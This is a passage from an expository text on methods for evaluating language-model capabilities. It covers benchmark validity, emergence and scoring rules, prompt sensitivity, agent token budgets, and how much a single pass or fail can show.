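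A strong argument for the causal account is that correlations can't distinguish a test of reasoning from a test of something that accompanies it. A set of benchmarks could show many of the expected correlations because all the scores depend on model size. Freiesleben answers that checking correlations is at least necessary, since a real causal structure would also produce them. That is true, but finding them isn't sufficient to show that a test measures reasoning. The causal account is also easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can alter part of a model and see whether its scores change.

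The best argument for the inferential account is that the same score can support one decision and not another. A good result in school mathematics might justify using a model to help with homework but not to file tax returns, and a network of abilities is not enough to determine which uses are justified. For a capability as narrow as two-digit addition, a network adds little, because the queries and the success condition already make the claim clear. Freiesleben accepts that inferential ideas will become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

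Networks therefore help most with broad words such as "reasoning", but the choice of network is a weak point. Freiesleben borrows a human one because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. Some evidence suggests that the human structure fits models badly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and settled for one mixed ability and one general factor. Freiesleben expects the network may need revision, but advises testers to suspect the benchmarks first when theory and data conflict. Under that policy, testers could keep using a wrong network for a long time unless they say in advance what result would count against it.

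### How researchers build benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best account of ordinary practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and selected 2,189 by keyword. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

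| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reusing data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Convenience sampling only | 12.3% |
| Convenience sampling along with other methods | 27.0% |
| Scoring by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reporting uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
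| Giving evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

When papers did define their subject, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about how the largest developers test their own models.

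Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose queries that represent the whole range. If they reuse data, they should report its limitations. They should also prepare for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions in training. Finally, they should use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid.

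The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers wanted to measure reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. A model tested without one may score differently. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 3 × (12 − 4), for the grader to calculate. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning".

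Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure construct validity statistically. He looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BBH, the collection of hard reasoning tasks. The standard method produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size.

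His alternative lets size influence several abilities, which affect scores along an S-shaped curve. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The tasks most closely tied to the first factor involved, roughly, counting and simple parsing. Those for the second involved inference and sensitivity to meaning, and those for the third involved keeping track of things over many steps.

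Kearns says the dominant factor disappeared because he accounted for size explicitly, but his own comparison suggests otherwise. When he kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. He also used the abilities to predict scores on held-out groups of questions. His method had a lower average error than an existing one (1.156 against 1.473) and did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His work supports distrusting a single score for general ability more strongly than it supports the particular abilities he proposes instead.

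### Capabilities that resist a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark needs queries that testers can reuse and a success condition that they can apply with reasonable effort. Discovery is hard to test this way because nobody has the answer yet when the tester writes the query. Once a model has found the answer and someone has published it, the query no longer tests discovery, since later models may have been trained on the answer. Checking an answer can also be slow. Software can verify a new formal mathematical proof, but a proposed drug may need years of trials.

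A success condition for poetry is hard to define. Anyone can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but experienced readers disagree about what makes it good. Testers can ask many readers to compare poems, and can report how much the readers' judgements vary. The result supports the narrower claim that the model writes poems these readers like.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) offer an indirect measure for tasks that are too hard or expensive to score directly. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each successive token. A model that can't yet solve the task may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, given the steps before them. The researchers combined several such measures for 18 models and tested the combination on tasks not used to choose it. Its rankings had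 an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for a measure of how well the models predicted ordinary web text.

The experts in this experiment were language models, and the tasks were exam and competition questions with known answers. A model that would have found a different solution might predict the expert's text badly, which is a drawback when measuring discovery because scientists often hope for different solutions.

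### How a scoring rule can make an ability appear suddenly

Even where the right answers are clear, the scoring rule can hide progress towards them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that appeared only in larger models. On some tasks, including arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

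Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that this probability rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If the answer has L tokens and the grader requires all to be right, the chance of a pass is about p^L. This treats the tokens as independent, which isn't quite true. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p. For five-token answers, the two scores compare as follows.

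| Chance that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Small tests make the effect stronger. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts, it will score zero on a test with 100 queries about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the scores improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities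 appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions.

The same thing can happen with any cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the continuous score of a model at scale s as Z_s and the pass mark as τ. The benchmark result is then the probability that Z_s is greater than τ, which can rise steeply while Z_s changes gradually. The book recommends trying a continuous score, varying the prompts and separating easy queries from hard ones before calling an ability emergent.

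The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim it does. The 2022 paper had already found three tasks on which the jump remained when partly correct answers earned credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions by the probability models assigned to the correct option. Scores still began to improve only once the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

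In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another source of sudden jumps. They trained hundreds of small models and tested whether they could add numbers longer than any seen in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. Yet at many sizes, one group mostly succeeded and another mostly failed, even when the models were graded with a continuous score. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump when a model happens to be in the successful group.

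Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they retrained a small language model 80 times on a mixture of news and four-option exam questions. One group of models scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The other scored close to zero because its models didn't answer in the required format. The groups really did differ, but mostly in whether they followed the format. A score far below guessing suggests that a test is measuring something other than knowledge of the answers.

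*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes an analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks, in which no benchmark showed the classic sharp transition. This may be expected if different models improve at different sizes, since the individual jumps would be hard to see in a large population.

An all-or-nothing rule can still be the right success condition. Someone who needs correct sums should score the model by exact match, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A model that gets each of five digits right 90% of the time gets about 41% of its sums wrong, if its errors are independent. Someone forecasting when a future model will be able to add should also look at partial credit, because it can start to rise while the exact-match score is still close to zero.

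## Fixing the conditions under which the model is tested

Two laboratories can use the same questions and grader but report different scores because one worded the questions differently or let the model reason for longer. A tester therefore has to fix these background conditions as well as the queries and the success condition. The table lists the conditions that most often matter.

| Condition | What the tester decides |
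|---|---|
| Model version | Which set of parameters to test, since developers may update a model without renaming it |
| Prompt wording | The words and layout that turn a query into an input |
| Examples | How many solved examples, if any, come before the query |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, and any limit on which tokens the procedure may draw |
| Reasoning budget | How many tokens the model may write before it has to answer |
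| Tools and scaffold | What other software the model can use, and how the results get back to it |
| Time | How many minutes a run may last |

She can hold each condition fixed, or vary it to find out how much the score depends on it.

### What belongs to the model

Identifying a model with its architecture and parameters, and treating everything else as background, is only a convention. The paper that proposed CAMA offers a rule for drawing this boundary, called the *fixed-point* perspective. Under this rule, it makes sense to count a feature of the surroundings as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in all their evaluations of the model.

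The tokenizer is on the border between part of the model and background condition. Developers train a model with one tokenizer and testers rarely replace it, which suggests that it is part of the model. But changing it can raise scores, as it did on the abstract puzzles, so CAMA's proponents count it as a background condition. Temperature is clearly a background condition, because testers routinely change it.

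Under the rule, what counts as part of the model depends on the tester's access. Companies often let outsiders use a model only through a website or a programming interface. The company may add hidden instructions before the user's message, filter the output, or connect the model to a search system without telling the user. An outside tester has to hold all of this fixed, so by the rule it is part of the model she is testing. The company's engineers can remove it, so for them it is background. Both should therefore say whether they mean the trained model or the product.

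Under this convention, any further training produces a new model, because it changes the parameters. If the new model scores lower, the grader may again be the cause. GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, but it had only started to format its code in a way that the grader didn't accept.

### How a capable model can fail

Test conditions can make a model fail at a task it is competent to do. Millière and Rathkopf call the causes of such failures *auxiliary factors* and describe three: extra task demands, too little computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

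A test makes an extra demand when it requires a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model can distinguish the grammatical "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied", a tester could ask it which sentence is better English. Or she could skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on six models, the most advanced being versions of GPT-3.5. Their tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, judging which of two words was more plausible (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and judging grammar. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results, though a few models did as well or better with a question on the first two tasks. Hu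 and Levy worded each question in three ways, and the answers matched the probabilities less closely as the wording became less like plain prediction.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence because extra time and resources don't help them. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or lets them reason first. This is a good reply because a model's parameters are the same with or without this help. But it doesn't follow that probabilities are always the right thing to measure. A teacher who wants a model to mark essays needs it to state its judgement, so answering the question is part of the capability she needs to measure. Many companies also don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities.

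Extra demands can make comparisons with people unfair. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the model has to choose "holds" rather than "hold" after "cabinets", to agree with "man", although the other two nouns are plural. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) found that language models did worse than chance on sentences of this kind, and people had done better in an earlier experiment. However, the people had practised on 40 sentences and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples.

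Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, repeated the test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and put two or eight correct sentences before each question. These sentences used different words from the test, and none had the hardest pattern. Without these examples, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions. In every condition, it made fewer errors than people when given two examples, and its error rate was below 10% when given eight. A model a tenth of the size also did better than people. When Lampinen added another level of nesting, Chinchilla made many more errors, but still fewer than people had made on the simpler sentences.

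Lampinen suggests that the examples indicate what kind of text the model should predict. Models learn from internet text that includes hurried comments full of mistakes, so a model without a prompt has little basis for predicting careful grammar. The examples may also have taught the model something, but people had far more practice, and Lampinen's reanalysis suggests that even after this practice they were close to chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. The comparison is still imperfect because the people looked for errors in Italian, while the models chose between two verbs in English. The original evidence no longer supports the claim that models are worse at grammar than people, though it would be rash to conclude that they are better.

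It can be hard to decide whether a demand is part of the capability being tested or extra to it. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter-string analogies, in which ABC becomes ABE and the task is to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or exceed average human performance on such analogies. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, so that the letter two places after O was no longer Q. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably without running a program.

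Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is extra if the part of the system that fails is not one of the parts that explain its success on ordinary problems. A model may know which letters follow O in the normal alphabet without counting, so counting would be an extra demand. But the model's familiarity with the alphabet might also have let it solve the ordinary problems without grasping the analogy. A tester could separate these explanations by numbering the letters of the shuffled alphabet in the prompt. If the model still failed, counting would not be the whole problem.

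The second auxiliary factor is too little computation. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't solve some multi-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers train to write out many such steps before answering, and testers can often control how many tokens these models use.

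Extra computation can help even if the model writes no extra text. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before choosing a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks into jars who had to buy larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With the same parameters and prompt, the model favored "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

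A tester who wants to measure how well a model performs without written reasoning can't rely on asking it for a bare answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 models both with a prompt that requested a bare answer and with a procedure that forced one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was between 7 and 18 percentage points higher when the bare answer was only requested, depending on the wording of the request, apparently because models often reasoned anyway. A study that used such a request as its baseline could therefore underestimate how much reasoning helps.

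The third factor, interference, arises when a model has learned a good method but something else inside it disrupts the results. Researchers have studied this in small models trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The models developed a general method for adding, but memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf take this to show competence without performance. But the obstacle is in the parameters, so changing the prompt or the budget may not remove it. It seems more accurate to say that such a model contains a mechanism for adding but can't yet add reliably. A tester could discover the mechanism only by looking inside the model.

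### How far the wording of a prompt moves scores

Many researchers have found that small changes in a prompt can move a benchmark score by several percentage points and change which model ranks first. More recent work suggests that the grading method caused much of this variation. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The grader compared the probabilities of the listed options instead of using the answers Gemma wrote, which can be misleading if the model would have started its answer some other way.

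When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A rule-based grader did almost as well on mathematics problems, where software could recognise equivalent expressions. These results are consistent with Hu and Levy's preference for probabilities, because the probabilities they compared, of whole sentences or words in context, were what they wanted to study.

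The effect on individual questions was larger than these averages suggest. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Changing the template can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, leaving the total score almost unchanged.

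Newer models still have some sensitivity to how a question is presented that better grading doesn't explain. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions without changing the right answer. It added typos or extra spaces, put stray characters around the prompt, added irrelevant context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points.

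| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. They show the worst change in each group, and the researchers ran each test only once, so the worst result partly reflects chance. The prompts also asked for only the answer's letter, and GPT-5 had little chance to reason. But reasoning may not help much. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from three of the most damaging changes to words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

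Ordinary differences in instructions hardly affect reasoning models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of these models on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another set out a detailed method, and a third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Switching off their reasoning lowered scores by up to 8 points. A prompt could hardly improve a score of 98%, but it could lower it substantially, and none of the three did. The two smallest models scored around 60%, and their results were not precise enough to rule out differences of more than two points between prompts.

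*CombEval* (2026) compared two wordings of the same counting problems. Average accuracy was similar for both wordings, but for GPT-5.1 and some other strong models, the share of problems solved under both was clearly lower than the share solved under either. The newest models were more consistent. Part of this gap could be chance, because a model that sometimes fails will also give inconsistent results when the same wording is repeated. Testers need to run such repeats before they can attribute the gap to the wording.

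Prompt wording therefore affects the average scores of the strongest models less than it once seemed to, provided that the prompts are clean, the models can reason and the grader marks correct answers as correct. It still matters for smaller models, messy inputs and individual queries.

### Success as a function of the budget

For *agents*, models that take a series of actions using tools, the budget often matters more than the wording of the prompt. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a model that had to build simulations of electronic circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it passed one of 48 runs, because it usually ran out before it had written anything. On two of the tasks, doubling the limit raised passes from one in eight runs to four in four. The prompt still stated the old limit, so the extra tokens themselves must have made the difference.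 These are very small numbers, but the first result alone would have suggested the model couldn't do the work at all.

A single success rate hides this, so testers can report a curve instead. Let T be the number of tokens that a run has used when it finishes. The success rate within a budget b is

S(b) = P(the run succeeds and T ≤ b)

where P stands for probability. A tester can estimate the whole curve from one set of long runs, by counting a run as a failure at every budget smaller than the number of tokens it used. This assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under a smaller limit. An agent that knew it had few tokens might hurry, in which case the curve would be too low at small budgets.

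*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries used this method to test two unnamed models, E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks. On the easier set, Intercode, model F succeeded in more than half its runs within 125,000 tokens and finished at only about 57%. On the harder set, Cybench, both models were still at about 5% after 150,000 tokens and finished at around 10% or less. These success rates had almost stopped rising before a million tokens.

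Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit made almost no difference, because the model was often repeating itself. The circuit-building model also kept reaching its limit, but a larger limit did help it. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't show whether a model needed more, and a tester has to raise the limit and see whether the results improve.

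The shape of the curve depends on the task as well as the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with both tokens and money spent. On a test of defending computer systems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some of its rivals, and extra spending often went on more searches after an agent had missed the important clue. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents tasked with training other models. An agent that used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as a simpler one did better on the easier tasks, with most of the gain coming early. On harder tasks it mostly refined its initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. The two agents also differed in design, so the extra tokens may not explain all of the gain.

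Tools can affect how many tokens an agent needs to succeed more than how often it succeeds. Seah and colleagues removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tool for giving commands to the operating system, but left the software behind both tools installed. The agents often worked around the missing tool, for instance by giving commands from inside a Python program. Their success rates fell, and their token use rose sharply. Without the Python tool, model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. A tester who wants to know what an agent can do without Python therefore has to uninstall Python as well as remove the tool for running it.

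The exercise also showed why testers should read the records of the runs. In about half of the Intercode runs the researchers examined, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. The agent failed to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been difficult because the test environment lacked something the agent needed, rather than because they required more skill.

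A claim that an agent can do a task should come with a budget, as in "in 60% of runs, within 200,000 tokens". Without a limit, the claim can become trivial. An agent with a large enough budget could open a lock with a four-digit code by trying all 10,000 combinations, which few people would call lock-picking. The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A company might set it at what a human worker would cost, while a security team should consider what a well-funded attacker could spend.

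### The same conditions or the best conditions

Testers comparing two models have to choose between testing both under the same conditions and testing each under the conditions that suit it best. HELM, a large project begun in 2022 to evaluate language models, used the same prompts for every model. Its designers knew that other prompts would have produced better scores and might have changed the ranking. But they regarded prompts as part of what users do, and avoided what they called "model-specific incantations". They hoped that future models would all work well with the same prompts.

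CAMA's proponents argue that a fair comparison should instead look for the conditions in which each model does best. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a similar point in 2020 about comparing humans with other animals and machines. The same conditions can hold back one subject more than another; for example, a test in dim light would favour a cat over a person. On this view, HELM's argument about users confuses what a model can do with what a person can do with the model.

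There is evidence that some prompts suit one model better than another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) looked for the best single template for each model on many datasets, and the models shared a best template on only about 30% of the datasets. In the joint exercise, model E led model F on Intercode by 11 percentage points with the basic prompt, by 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and by 12 when it included a worked example. Each comparison used the same prompt for both models, so requiring identical conditions doesn't by itself determine the size of the gap.

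The same setting can affect two models differently if their software differs. Seah and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 and found that model E did worse above 0.85, while model F changed less. But the software for model F drew only from the 64 highest-scoring tokens and excluded the least likely of those. The software for model E had no such limits, so a high temperature gave it many more chances to pick a bad token.

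The best-conditions rule has its own problems. A prompt might contain the answers, so CAMA is limited to conditions in which the model really attempts the task. People also search harder for good prompts for some models than for others. A developer may spend weeks on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. Searching also inflates scores. Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts, each with a true success rate of 70%, on separate random samples of 100 queries. The highest of the twenty scores will average about 78% through luck alone.

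Testers can reduce both problems by searching for the best prompt for each model separately, with the same amount of search for every model. They choose the prompt on one set of queries and measure the score on another. This takes more work than HELM's method, and a short search may still miss the prompt that a model needs, which is a serious problem when someone wants to prove that the model lacks a capability.

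Testing each model under the conditions that suit it best is the right way to find out which is more capable, because a model doesn't become less capable when a tester picks a prompt that suits another model better. Identical conditions are right for a customer who already has a fixed prompt and wants to know which model to use with it. They are also useful for routine tracking, where low cost and easy repetition matter more than measuring each model's best performance.

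Budgets complicate both approaches. Models given the same number of tokens may use different amounts of money and time, since they differ in price and speed, and their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The curves of score against budget may also cross. If one model solves 50% of tasks at one dollar per task and 55% at ten dollars, while another solves 30% at one dollar and 80% at ten, the first is better for someone with a dollar to spend per task and the second for someone with ten.

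## What a single pass or fail can show

After choosing the query, the success condition and the background conditions, a tester could simply run the model once and take the result as the verdict. The philosophers who proposed CAMA call this the *naive evaluation protocol*. It has four steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation of the ability and generate one query from it.
2. Choose one set of background conditions.
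3. Run the model on the resulting input.
4. If the model passes, conclude that it has the ability. If it fails, conclude that it lacks the ability.

They introduce the protocol only to reject it. But people often argue from a single result, such as a chatbot's one absurd answer or a headline about one solved problem, and doing so is sometimes justified.

### How the naive protocol goes wrong

Suppose a tester hands Kevin one forged vase and he correctly calls it a forgery. Under the protocol, this counts as being able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, although he would have been right half the time by tossing a coin. Similarly, a language model instructed to answer 23 + 34 with a random whole number from 50 to 60 will give the right sum about one time in eleven.

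In the extreme case, a program that draws every token uniformly at random, which the philosophers call UNIFORM, would pass any test in a lucky enough run. The protocol would then credit it with the ability. The philosophers conclude that a model has to succeed across a range of queries to count as having the ability.

UNIFORM shows that a program can pass without having the ability, but this doesn't make a pass weak evidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is (1/50,000)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A tester who saw an unknown program give that answer on its first attempt could be practically certain that the program wasn't UNIFORM.

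An agent can also reach a right answer by bad reasoning, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a guide to testing AI systems in companies. A tester has to examine the steps to find out whether the agent is likely to be right again. The guide treats one passing run as weak evidence, and consistently high scores on many inputs over several weeks as strong evidence. This is good advice for a company that needs a system to work every day, but as a general rule it leaves out how hard the test was to pass by accident.

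A single failure under the naive protocol doesn't show that the capability is missing, either. Kevin might fail because he is distracted or the light is poor. The imaginary customer-support system that looks up the order in 64% of runs at temperature 1 would fail a single test 36% of the time. Prompt wording can also change the result on a single question, so two testers following the protocol with different prompt templates could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

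### When one success is enough

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old and famous problem in algebra. He had worked with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point, and according to the conjecture, it can also be reversed as a whole. A counterexample is therefore a map whose determinant is never zero but which sends two different points to the same place.

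The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by substituting the numbers. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a further check with Isabelle, software that verifies every step of a proof.

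Luck is a very poor explanation of this success, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*. For a typical map of this kind, the determinant would be a polynomial with terms up to degree 18, and every term except the constant has to cancel, which gives roughly 1,300 equations. The map's three polynomials, each of degree seven in three variables, have 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

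Mathematicians have since explained the map geometrically as a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different pairs of these polynomials can have the same product, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. A search that used this geometry would have been much more likely to succeed than a blind one. If the model did search this way, that doesn't count against it, because finding and using such structure is a large part of mathematical ability.

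Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because mathematicians had known of no counterexample that the model could have memorised. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the discovery, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This reply is much weaker evidence, since a model may have information that a particular question doesn't bring out.

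The model's share of the credit is less certain. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The success therefore shows what the model could do when mathematicians chose the problem and worked with it. It still refutes the claim that language models could contribute nothing to a problem this difficult, because a single exception disproves a claim that something never happens.

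For some harms, one success may be all that matters. If a model writes a working exploit in one attempt out of a thousand, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and 5,000 attempts raise the chance to 99%. The attacker doesn't need a reliable model as long as a working exploit is easy to recognise. A model that gives a correct recipe for a poison once in a thousand attempts is much less useful to someone who can't tell the correct recipe from the 999 wrong ones.

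UNIFORM could also write the exploit in principle, but it still isn't dangerous, because nobody could run it enough times for that to happen. One observed success is alarming because it is evidence that the success rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker.

### Weighing a result with Bayes' rule

The dispute is mostly about how likely a pass would be if the model lacked the ability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let π be the tester's probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let s be the chance that a model with the ability passes, and g the chance that a model without it passes. Then

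P(able | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)g)

P(able | fail) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − g))

where the left-hand sides are the probabilities that the model is able, given a pass or a fail.

If half of a group of 1,000 models have the ability, π is 0.5. Suppose the able models pass 90% of the time, while the others guess among four options and pass 25% of the time. On average, 450 able models and 125 guessing ones pass, so a model that passes has the ability with probability 450/575, or 0.78. Another 50 able models and 375 guessing ones fail, so a model that fails has the ability with probability 50/425, or 0.12. The table adds two other results and shows how the probabilities change if the tester starts out sceptical or confident.

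| Result | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, four options | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Three passes in a row, four options | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| One pass, guessing works once in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| One fail, four options | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

One pass on a question that is hard to guess is stronger evidence than three passes on questions with four options. It would raise even a tester's initial probability of 0.01 that the model has the ability to 0.90. But a tester who was confident that the model had the ability may still think so after one fail, while a more doubtful tester concludes that it probably doesn't, without either reasoning badly.

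These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that an able model passes 90% of the time, which is partly about the test conditions. Suppose that a bad prompt or a small token budget reduces this to 20%, on a question where guessing works once in a thousand. If the probability that the model has the capability starts at 0.5, a pass still raises it to 0.995, but a fail lowers it only to 0.44, compared with 0.09 under good conditions. A fail under poor conditions is therefore almost no evidence, although a pass is hardly weakened. The agent that passed one of 48 runs when it had too few tokens to build its circuit simulations is an extreme example. Many failures under varied conditions can be much stronger evidence than one.

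The value of g has to cover every way a model without the ability could pass, including guessing, memorising the answer, and giving a wrong answer that the grader accepts. If memorisation and grader errors add five percentage points to g, one pass on the hard-to-guess question gives 0.95 instead of 0.999. The evidence from the Jacobian counterexample is so strong because there was nothing to memorise and anyone can check the answer, which rules out grader error.

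The figure for three passes also assumes that the passes are independent. That is reasonable if the tester asks three different questions and a model without the capability would guess separately on each. But if the tester asks the same question three times, a model with a mistaken method that happens to pick the right option may pass every time, so three passes would be little more evidence of the capability than one.

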